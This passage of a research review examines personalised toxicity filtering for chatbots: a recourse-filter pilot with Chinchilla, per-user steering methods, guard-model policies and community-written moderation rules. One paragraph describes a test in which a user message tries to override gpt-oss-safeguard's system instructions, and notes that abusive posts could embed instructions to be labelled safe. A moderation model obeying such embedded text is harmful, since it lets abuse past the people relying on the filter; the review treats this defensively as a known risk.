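When a phrase falls in the middle range, a personal list can make distinctions that a single threshold can't. One of the people Chance and colleagues interviewed said that the n-word signals malice more strongly when it ends in "-er" than when it ends in "-a". A user could exempt only one of the spellings. Another interviewee, who is trans, thought cisgender gay men had reclaimed the f-word, and didn't use it for themselves. That person could keep the word blocked without blocking it for anyone else.

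### The pilot study

Chien and colleagues recruited their volunteers through Google DeepMind's internal chat channels on responsible AI and sociotechnical research. Each volunteer talked about "identity" for up to ten minutes with Chinchilla, a language model the company introduced in 2022, and then had a second conversation using the other version of the filter. The order of the versions was random, and the instructions didn't explain how they differed. The ordinary version replaced any answer that reached a single threshold of 0.35 with the default message. Three volunteers failed an attention check, which left 27 for the analysis.

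Participants accepted every offer to view a flagged answer. When the chatbot then asked about future filtering, they chose to adjust it 68.3% of the time, chose not to 14.5%, and put off the decision 17.1%. The filter triggered an average of 2.4 times per conversation with recourse and 4.8 times without it. Conversations averaged 21 user messages with recourse and 24 without, so the filter triggered on roughly one reply in nine with recourse and one in five without.

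Chien and colleagues take the 68.3% as a sign that people wanted looser filtering, but the wording of the question makes this uncertain. The chatbot asked, "should we filter responses like this in the future?" Someone who took that literally and answered "yes" would be asking for more filtering. The researchers' interpretation is plausible, because it would be odd for people who had just chosen to see every flagged answer to want most such answers blocked. But some participants may have read the answer, disliked it and wanted similar answers filtered.

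After each conversation, participants filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-question survey scored from 0 to 100. The average score was 66.8 with recourse and 58.9 without it, a difference of 7.9 points (95% interval 2.6 to 13.8). Participants also rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows how much recourse changed these ratings.

| Statement about the chatbot | Change with recourse | 95% interval |
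|---|---|---|
| It is easy to use | +0.57 | 0.06 to 1.13 |
| It meets my requirements | +0.61 | 0.14 to 1.08 |
| It allows me to modify its responses | −0.81 | −1.56 to −0.19 |
| It was easy to modify its responses | −0.72 | −1.29 to −0.15 |

All the intervals are wide. The drop of 0.81, for example, could be anywhere from a fifth of a point to a point and a half. Chien and colleagues conclude that recourse need not burden users much, but they report no results for the questionnaire item that asked whether participants had spent too much time correcting the chatbot.

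### What participants ran into

The comments show more clearly why a filter is frustrating. One participant got so many "I don't know" replies about race and LGBT rights that they mostly talked about class instead. Another tried to work out which questions about identity wouldn't set off the filter.

Others didn't realise a filter was involved, despite the tag on the default message. One wrote that they hadn't known anyone edited the chatbot's replies. Someone who doesn't know that a filter exists will take "I don't know" to mean that the chatbot doesn't have an answer. Another person liked the warnings and the chance to see the reasoning behind them.

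Chien and colleagues also read the answers that the filter had flagged. Besides the one about bi-erasure, they found a list of feminist books that included Mary Wollstonecraft's *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*. In another case, a user asked what someone might say to offend a working-class person, and the filter flagged the examples in the answer.

Some other outputs were more troubling. The chatbot made unfounded claims about users, such as "You're male" and "Because you're black", and said that women were better coders than men. The researchers accept that a filter may be right to block some of these statements, but suggest that seeing them could help users understand the model's biases. This is a reason to offer recourse even when the filter is right, at least to people who want to examine the model.

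### Why users felt less able to change the answers

Chien and colleagues hadn't expected recourse to make participants feel less able to modify the chatbot's responses. They suggest that it raised people's hopes of controlling the chatbot and then disappointed them. This fits the design, in which the chatbot asks for the user's opinion and so implies that it will make a difference. In a ten-minute conversation, the user may never see that difference, because a successful exemption just means that the chatbot doesn't interrupt the next time.

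The wording of the statements may also partly explain the low ratings. The statements were about modifying responses, which the recourse filter doesn't let anyone do. It can reveal or hide an answer, but it can't make one less vague, less rude or more relevant. Participants may have noticed this once the chatbot had shown them exactly what they could control. The low ratings would then be accurate, and wouldn't mean that people felt they had less say over what the filter blocked.

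Participants' comments also support this. Chinchilla answered two participants in Chinese no matter what they wrote, and another complained of getting memes instead of words. A phrase list can't fix either problem. Chien and colleagues think the comments may mean that participants wanted to change the actual responses but couldn't. In *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025), people who tried a later tool that transforms unwanted social media posts said they felt more in control.

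Research on appeals suggests that the problem isn't limited to this filter. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, ran a large online experiment on several ways of appealing against social media moderation. None made people feel more in control, or made the decisions seem fairer, than having no appeal. Some people who wrote appeals objected to the purpose of moderation or to leaving it to software, and reversing one decision doesn't address those objections.

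Participants' sense of being able to change the answers fell, so the usability gain must have come from something else. One possibility is a placebo effect, in which people like a product better just because it has a setting to adjust. But *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller effect of this kind on social media than earlier research had reported. A simpler explanation is that participants ran into fewer dead ends.

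### A looser filter might have done as well

If fewer dead ends explain the gain, users may not have needed a choice. Because participants accepted every offer, they could see nearly everything that scored below 0.7. An ordinary filter with its threshold at 0.7 would have shown them much the same answers without offering a choice. The study's most serious weakness is that Chien and colleagues compared recourse only with a fixed threshold of 0.35, so their results can't separate the benefit of choosing from the benefit of a looser filter.

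The average number of triggered filters fell from 4.8 to 2.4. Chien and colleagues attribute this to the participants' choices about future filtering, but the two versions also used different thresholds. The ordinary version gave the default message for any score of 0.35 or more, while the recourse version gave it mainly for scores of 0.7 or more. If the count covers only default messages, as a table in the paper suggests, it would probably have fallen even if nobody had exempted a phrase. The medians (2 and 3) were also closer together than the averages, so a few conversations with many blocked answers account for much of the gap between the averages.

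The ordinary version scored each answer as a whole, while the recourse version scored it by its worst phrase. A bad phrase can easily score higher than an otherwise harmless long answer that contains it, so the recourse version may have flagged more answers to begin with.

The researchers also chose both thresholds so that participants would often see the recourse offer. With a lower threshold of 0.35, the filter blocked a lot of harmless text, which made the ordinary version especially annoying. In a product that blocked less by default, recourse would have less to improve, and many users might never see the offer.

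### Who took part

The people who tested the filter worked at a technology company and had joined discussion groups about responsible AI. They were probably more curious about flagged text than most users, which could explain why nobody turned down an offer to see it. Someone who has had a slur shouted at them may well decline, but the offer itself would still expose them to the word, because it lists the flagged phrases before asking whether they want to see the answer.

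Chien and colleagues didn't ask participants about their race, gender, sexuality or disability. Some participants may have belonged to the communities that toxicity filters serve worst, but the results can't show whether recourse helped them more or less than anyone else. The researchers acknowledge that technology workers don't represent the wider population, and say future work should involve the people most affected.

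Those people may also have different concerns about having their choices recorded. The study stored the phrases each participant approved and blocked, and Chien and colleagues suggest that such choices could help correct bias in toxicity scoring. Developers would gain useful data from people who know the language. But a list of approved phrases could reveal that someone is gay or transgender, which some users prefer to keep from chatbots.

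The experiment's use of Chinchilla is another limitation. Current chatbots are much less likely to reply in the wrong language, so participants would have fewer unrelated problems to complain about. But their training also makes them refuse some requests. When a chatbot writes only a refusal, there is no hidden answer for the user to request, so a second threshold would make no difference.

### Repeating the study

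Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with Black, LGBTQ+ or disabled users. *Ignorance is not Bliss* (Heung, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the nearest study with an affected community, showed 23 disabled social media users several designs for filtering ableist comments. Most preferred to choose which types of ableism to filter, because they found it easier to understand what the filter would catch. They also liked content warnings that let them decide whether to look, which is close to what the recourse filter offers. Participants worried that AI would wrongly filter posts with reclaimed words. But they were judging designs for filtering other people's comments, not using a chatbot, so we can't infer from their answers whether they would find Chien and colleagues' filter helpful or tiresome.

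The experiment can't be repeated exactly once Jigsaw closes Perspective. A researcher using a newer system would need one that gives a score, such as Omni-Moderation or ShieldGemma, because a verdict of safe or unsafe has no middle range. ShieldGemma doesn't explain its scores, so the researcher would need another way to tell users what triggered them. A new scorer also might not put the right answers in the middle range, given how poorly the guards handled reclaimed slurs in the audit by Chance and Chang.

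A more informative experiment would add a third group of conversations with a fixed threshold of 0.7. If people rated that version as highly as the one with recourse, developers could loosen the filter without asking users questions. If people from the affected communities preferred recourse, or if some of them turned down offers that others accepted, that would be a good reason to let each person decide. The second question would also need rewording, perhaps as "Show answers like this without asking next time?", so that "yes" could mean only one thing.

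## Control by users and communities beyond a threshold

Chien and colleagues' volunteers could reveal an answer that the filter had hidden, but they couldn't change how the model wrote the next one. Other researchers have tried to adapt a model's writing to each user. Companies can also write the policy that a guard model applies, and communities can supply their own rules or explanations.

### Fitting answers to one person

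In *Beyond a Global Norm*, Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways to adapt a language model's answers to one user's sensitivity to toxic language. None requires retraining, so a single model could serve users with different tolerances.

The team started with PRISM, a public dataset that records who gave each rating of a chatbot's answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. Perspective scored the answers in six categories: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. The researchers then calculated each user's sensitivity to each category as a weighted average:

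sensitivity = Σ(*d* × *t*) ÷ Σ*d*

Here *t* is an answer's Perspective score, and *d* is 1 − (the user's rating / 100), so disliked answers count for more. Σ is the sum over all the answers the user rated.

Suppose a user gives 20 to an answer with an insult score of 0.6 and 90 to an answer with a score of 0.1. The weights are 0.8 and 0.1, so the user's sensitivity to insults is (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1) ÷ 0.9, or about 0.54. A user who gave the opposite ratings would get about 0.16.

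The team then generated answers to 200 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, running each method three times. They measured error as the average difference, across the six Perspective categories, between each answer's scores and those of the answer the user had rated highest for the same prompt. The table shows how much each method reduced this error, and whether the reductions were mainly in the categories each user was most sensitive to.

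| Method | When it acts | What it does | Reduction in error | Fitted to the user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL | Before writing | Adds a safety instruction and three examples from the user's most sensitive category | 47.4% | Hardly |
| PBPO | Before writing | Has a second model rewrite the prompt in more neutral words | 28.4% | Hardly |
| PCAA | During writing | Shifts hidden states towards answers people preferred, with an adjustment for the user | 34.6% | More so |
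| CGD | During writing | Makes words less likely if a classifier scores them high in the user's sensitive categories | 33.6% | More so |
| EADS | During writing | Favours words that are likelier after a polite prompt than after a toxic one | 28.9% | Hardly |
| CRR-L1 | After writing | Picks the draft, out of eight, that is closest to the user's target | 31.2% | More so |
| CRR-M | After writing | Does the same, but allows for overlap between categories | 28.5% | More so |

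### Milder for everyone

A method can do well on this measure without adapting to individual users. If most users' favourite answers were mild, making every answer milder will reduce the error for most of them.

To check for this, Diaconescu and colleagues subtracted what all users had in common from both their sensitivities and their improvements. They then tested whether the remaining improvements matched each user's own profile better than a randomly chosen one. URIAL, which reduced the error most, did little better than chance. This makes sense because URIAL gives everyone the same safety instruction and varies only the three examples. It also scored lowest of the seven on a test of general knowledge, while EADS kept the most knowledge and produced the most fluent text.

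Although the averages did not show it, PBPO increased the error for mixed-race users, who would have been better off with the unsteered model. URIAL worked well for the same group. The groups differed in size, and a small one could get an odd result by chance, but one example shows how rewriting a prompt can go wrong. A user wrote "Males being falsely accused of sexual harassment", and PBPO changed this to "Unjust accusations against men regarding sexual misconduct". The error for that answer rose by 67.4%, even though the new wording seems harmless.

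The results also seem to depend heavily on the settings and the run. In one validation run, EADS reduced the error by only 2.1% at the strength the team later chose, far below its average reduction in the main test.

Steering can change what an answer claims as well as its tone. When the prompt asked whether Islam is a peaceful religion, the unsteered model wrote about "conquests, wars, and conflicts". For a user with high sensitivity to identity attacks, CGD produced an answer about "compassion, tolerance, and coexistence" and reduced the error by 94.5%. A Muslim user may be glad to avoid the first answer, but a user with a different profile could still get it. Neither would know that the other had received a different account of Islam.

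### What the profile leaves out

The researchers used ratings to infer how much rudeness the PRISM participants could tolerate, rather than asking them. But people can also dislike an answer because it is dull or wrong. The profile also depends on which answers a user saw. If every answer had an insult score of 0.6, the formula would give 0.6 whether the user had mostly liked or disliked them, because the weights cancel out.

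Perspective's biases can distort the profile too. Suppose a gay user asks mostly about gay history, and Perspective gives the answers high scores for identity attack because they contain the word "gay". The formula would make this user look very sensitive to identity attacks. CGD relies on Detoxify, which has similar biases, so it could then steer the model away from gay history.

Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge that the profiles may reflect classifier bias and exposure to toxic text as much as real sensitivity. They warn that personalisation could suppress dialect and reclaimed language, or pull unusual ways of speaking towards the average. They want any such system to be open to inspection. A developer could go further and let users correct their own profiles.

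*Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) proposes learning a user's thresholds from labels that individuals have given to texts, and predicts that people with very strict or very lenient standards will benefit most. These labels should indicate sensitivity better than ratings of whole answers do, but people have to read unpleasant text to provide them.

### Policies written by the product's owner

A company that runs a chatbot or forum can control its filter more directly by writing the policy for a guard model. OpenAI released one such model, gpt-oss-safeguard, under a licence that lets anyone download and modify it. A small forum with suitable hardware could therefore run the model without sending members' posts to another company. OpenAI's user guide, written with the online safety organisation ROOST, covers how to word a policy and how long to make it.

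The people who use the finished product have less control. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes a "prompt stack", in which the model developer's instructions take priority over those from companies that build on the model, and the user's instructions come last. A user can ask a chatbot to treat "queer" as an ordinary word, but the request works only if the higher-priority instructions allow it. The request also affects only the chatbot, so a separate guard model could still block the answer.

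This order exists partly to stop users from switching off protections, but models don't always follow it. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user's message was designed to make gpt-oss-safeguard write "access granted" against the instructions in its system message. The larger version resisted 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%. The test used the model as a chatbot, which OpenAI advises against. The result still suggests a risk for moderation, because an abusive post could include an instruction to label the post safe.

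A community may also want to write its policy in its own language. On a translated test of general knowledge, the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 85.3% in Spanish, 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba. OpenAI points out that this test doesn't measure moderation, but a model that understands Yoruba less well would probably apply a Yoruba policy less well.

The guard's written reasoning may not give users a reliable basis for challenging a decision, because OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material that doesn't reflect the policy. A forum that passed it on to a member could be giving the wrong reason for removing a post. Rewording the policy may not fix a bad decision either. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed slurs to prompts, some systems improved and others got worse.

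Changing a guard model's policy cannot stop the chatbot itself from refusing. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes a method called CoSA, which prepares a model to follow safety settings chosen by the user, so the settings can change without retraining. The paper also notes that little of the research on serving people with different values addresses when models should refuse.

### Personal settings on social media

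Social media users have had personal filters for longer, and research on these filters gives some idea of how people would use similar settings in a chatbot. Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 24 users for *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023), making a particular effort to recruit Black and LGBT people. Participants tried four controls on a mock feed of 30 comments: a word filter, an on-off switch for toxicity, a slider for how toxic a comment had to be before the filter removed it, and a slider for how many of the toxic comments to remove.

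Many people were reluctant to filter strictly because they feared missing something. One woman who had received rape threats wanted to keep seeing threatening posts because they could warn her of danger offline. Her reason doesn't apply to a chatbot's answers, but the fear of missing something probably does, because the user has asked for the answer. That fear may help explain why everyone in Chien and colleagues' pilot chose to see the flagged text.

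Participants understood the word filter best. They found the sliders and categories harder to predict, partly because platforms rarely define terms such as "hateful" precisely. But someone who uses a word filter to block a slur also blocks messages from friends who use it with affection. Jhaver and colleagues suggest letting users make exceptions for particular groups of people or cultural contexts, and showing them examples of what each setting would remove.

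The mock feed included only comments whose raters gave toxicity scores within one point of each other on a five-point scale. This probably excluded most reclaimed slurs and other disputed language, for which personal settings would matter most.

Jhaver and colleagues also cite a survey of 983 American internet users, in which 52.4% preferred a personal setting to platform-wide moderation for handling hate speech. *Take the Power Back* (2026) cites what appears to be the same survey as evidence that users prefer personal tools. The survey's margin of error is about three percentage points, so users could be evenly split.

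### Explanations from a community

Volunteers who moderate a forum argue over hard cases and revise the rules as they go. Neumann and colleagues worry that this will stop if a model applies the rules for them. The volunteers would see fewer difficult posts and lose some of their knowledge of the community. They might reword rules to suit the model, or keep its instructions secret so that people can't get around them. The paper argues this case without testing it in an experiment. It recommends that models help human moderators and that users be able to appeal.

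In *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) gave a model a community's explanations as well as instructions. They worked with 22 people from two minorities in Bangladesh: Hindus and the Chakma, a mostly Buddhist Indigenous people. For a month, participants shared posts they found insensitive but members of the majority often considered harmless. They explained their objections using scripture, their own experience and documents on Indigenous rights. The researchers collected 132 examples.

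When someone submits a post, Mod-Guide searches this collection for similar passages and adds them to GPT-4's prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The community can add or withdraw an explanation without retraining the model.

One post mocked people who wanted the army to leave the hills where many Indigenous communities live, telling them they didn't know how little they knew. Without the community's explanations, GPT-4 found nothing insensitive in the post. With them, it described the post as potentially dismissive or condescending, which an expert on Indigenous issues considered more accurate. In another post, GPT-4 flagged an offensive term for ethnic minorities but missed an obscenity aimed at Indigenous women, with or without the explanations.

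The evidence that the explanations helped is weak. Two experts reviewed the responses to ten posts from the collection, so the search could find the explanation that participants had written for the post under review. The collection contained only posts that participants had found insensitive, so the experts couldn't tell whether Mod-Guide would object to harmless ones. Another 15 people chose the most useful feedback from GPT-4 in five roles, such as teacher, mediator and judge, but they compared the roles, not the versions with and without the explanations.

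### Training on a community's judgements

Community members can also label the data that developers use to train a classifier. *ModelCitizens* (2025) collected toxicity labels from members of the targeted groups and from outsiders, and found that the two often differed. A version of Llama trained to match the group members' labels outperformed every other system tested, with a gain of 5.5% on the main test and 9% on posts with surrounding conversation. A language model wrote those conversations, so the gain might differ with real ones.

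In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to the model that writes the text. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. The raters disagreed about 85% of the answers. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings wrote slightly less toxic text than models trained on men's.

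How the researchers handled disagreement made a bigger difference. They trained seven models on the ratings in several ways and used GPT-4o-mini to judge how much each way lowered toxicity.

| How the ratings were combined | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings kept | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater chosen for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

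Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that majority voting suppresses minority views and makes training less effective. But averaging the ratings did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though an average also hides who disagreed. Much of the benefit may therefore come from recording how toxic people found an answer, rather than from preserving any group's perspective. Requiring full agreement may have done poorly because it left too little data, since raters agreed on only about 15% of the answers. The experiment also didn't test whether the models treated communities more fairly.

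### Rules from the general public

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to serve people with different values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes three versions. A model can present a range of reasonable answers, take on a perspective that someone specifies, or express each view in proportion to how common it is in a population. If a user asked whether "queer" is an acceptable word, a model that matched the whole population would rarely give the view of a small community.

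*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model presents a range of views, someone must still decide which are acceptable, and that this could silence marginalised people whose opinions fall outside the mainstream. Letting users choose a perspective avoids this, but it may only reinforce what they already believe.

The best evidence that group-written rules can reduce bias comes from *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), an experiment with the general public. It used Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic that trains a model using a written list of principles. Researchers drew up a list from the views of a representative sample of Americans and compared the resulting model with one trained on Anthropic's standard list. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias in every category tested, especially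 disability, and was equally helpful and harmless. The public's list put more emphasis on accessibility and objectivity, which may explain some of the improvement.

The comparison measured social bias, so it doesn't show that the public's model would handle African American English or reclaimed slurs better. A national sample is also poorly suited to writing rules about such language. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants choose govern everyone. A group that makes up 1% of the population would have about ten members in a representative sample of 1,000. They could explain why a word matters to them, but they couldn't outvote the rest. A developer could give affected communities more seats, as in Gordon and colleagues' juries, but would then have to justify the allocation.

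### Who does the work

In 2021 Intel demonstrated Bleep, a tool that filtered abuse out of voice chat in video games. Players could set separate sliders for categories such as misogyny. Jhaver and colleagues recount that critics objected to presenting racism as a setting to turn up and down, and that one asked why "the onus" should be on the user. But a trans woman who constantly heard abuse while gaming welcomed a tool that would spare her from muting people one by one.

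Platforms can offer optional settings alongside general protection. Jhaver's participants all agreed that platforms should remove the worst material, such as calls to violence, for everyone. Users would then need to adjust the settings only for material on which people reasonably differ. But if the default filter wrongly flags reclaimed words, the people who use them still have to correct it, while most others can leave the settings alone.

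A community organisation could share out this work by maintaining a policy that members adopt and adjust. Someone would still have to write and update it, and developers who benefit should probably pay for that.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* notes that many communities, particularly Indigenous groups, do not want developers to collect their data and opinions for training. Withdrawing a contribution is easier from a searchable collection like Mod-Guide's than from a trained model, because the collection's owners can delete an entry, but developers cannot do the same with text the model has already learned from.

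### Settings that help abusers

A personal filter on social media changes only what its owner sees, but in a chatbot it can also change what the owner can produce. Someone who loosens a filter, supposedly to discuss reclaimed slurs, could get the chatbot to write insults about a neighbour and then post them elsewhere. Diaconescu and colleagues warn that personalisation could weaken safeguards in this way, and argue that it should operate only within broader safety limits.

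An outer limit like the upper threshold in Chien and colleagues' filter would stop some of this abuse, but it could also block harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. Developers could instead let users loosen the filter for words but keep the rules on harassment fixed.

### Telling a system who you are

A chatbot could adapt to a community's language if users said which community they belonged to. But users have good reason not to say, because in controlled tests some models gave stereotyped advice or refused requests more often after users disclosed an identity.

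Identity is also an unreliable guide to what a person wants. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* reports that adding demographic details to a prompt can bring a model's answers closer to a group's opinions, but that the choice of model sometimes matters more than the details. Asking about language directly, with a setting such as "don't treat 'queer' as an insult", would be safer. Users could then adjust the filter without stating their sexuality, though someone who saw the setting might guess it.

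A system can infer a user's profile from ordinary ratings instead of asking about identity. This still raises a privacy problem, because the user can't easily withhold an inferred profile the way they could decline to answer a question.

### Disagreement within a community

Any rule made on behalf of a community will overrule some of its members. Chance and colleagues showed raters posts containing slurs that the raters' own community had reclaimed, and asked whether each post used the slur in a reclaimed way. All the raters agreed on only 11% to 13% of the posts, so a single community policy on such words would have little consensus behind it.

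This is a good reason to let individuals depart from a community's policy, but the policy is still useful as a default for members who never change the settings. A default written by people who know the language is likely to be better than one based on strangers' votes. It also matters which members of the community write it. Most of the Hindu participants in the study by Das and colleagues came from underprivileged castes, and the researchers saw this as a way to resist upper-caste interpretations of Hindu belief.

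A collection of explanations can preserve disagreement more easily than a single rule can. One Hindu participant defended the use of idols in worship while acknowledging that some believers worship without them, and Mod-Guide's collection can include both views. But the system retrieves only two passages at a time, and one of them may be the original post, so GPT-4 could easily receive only one side of an argument.
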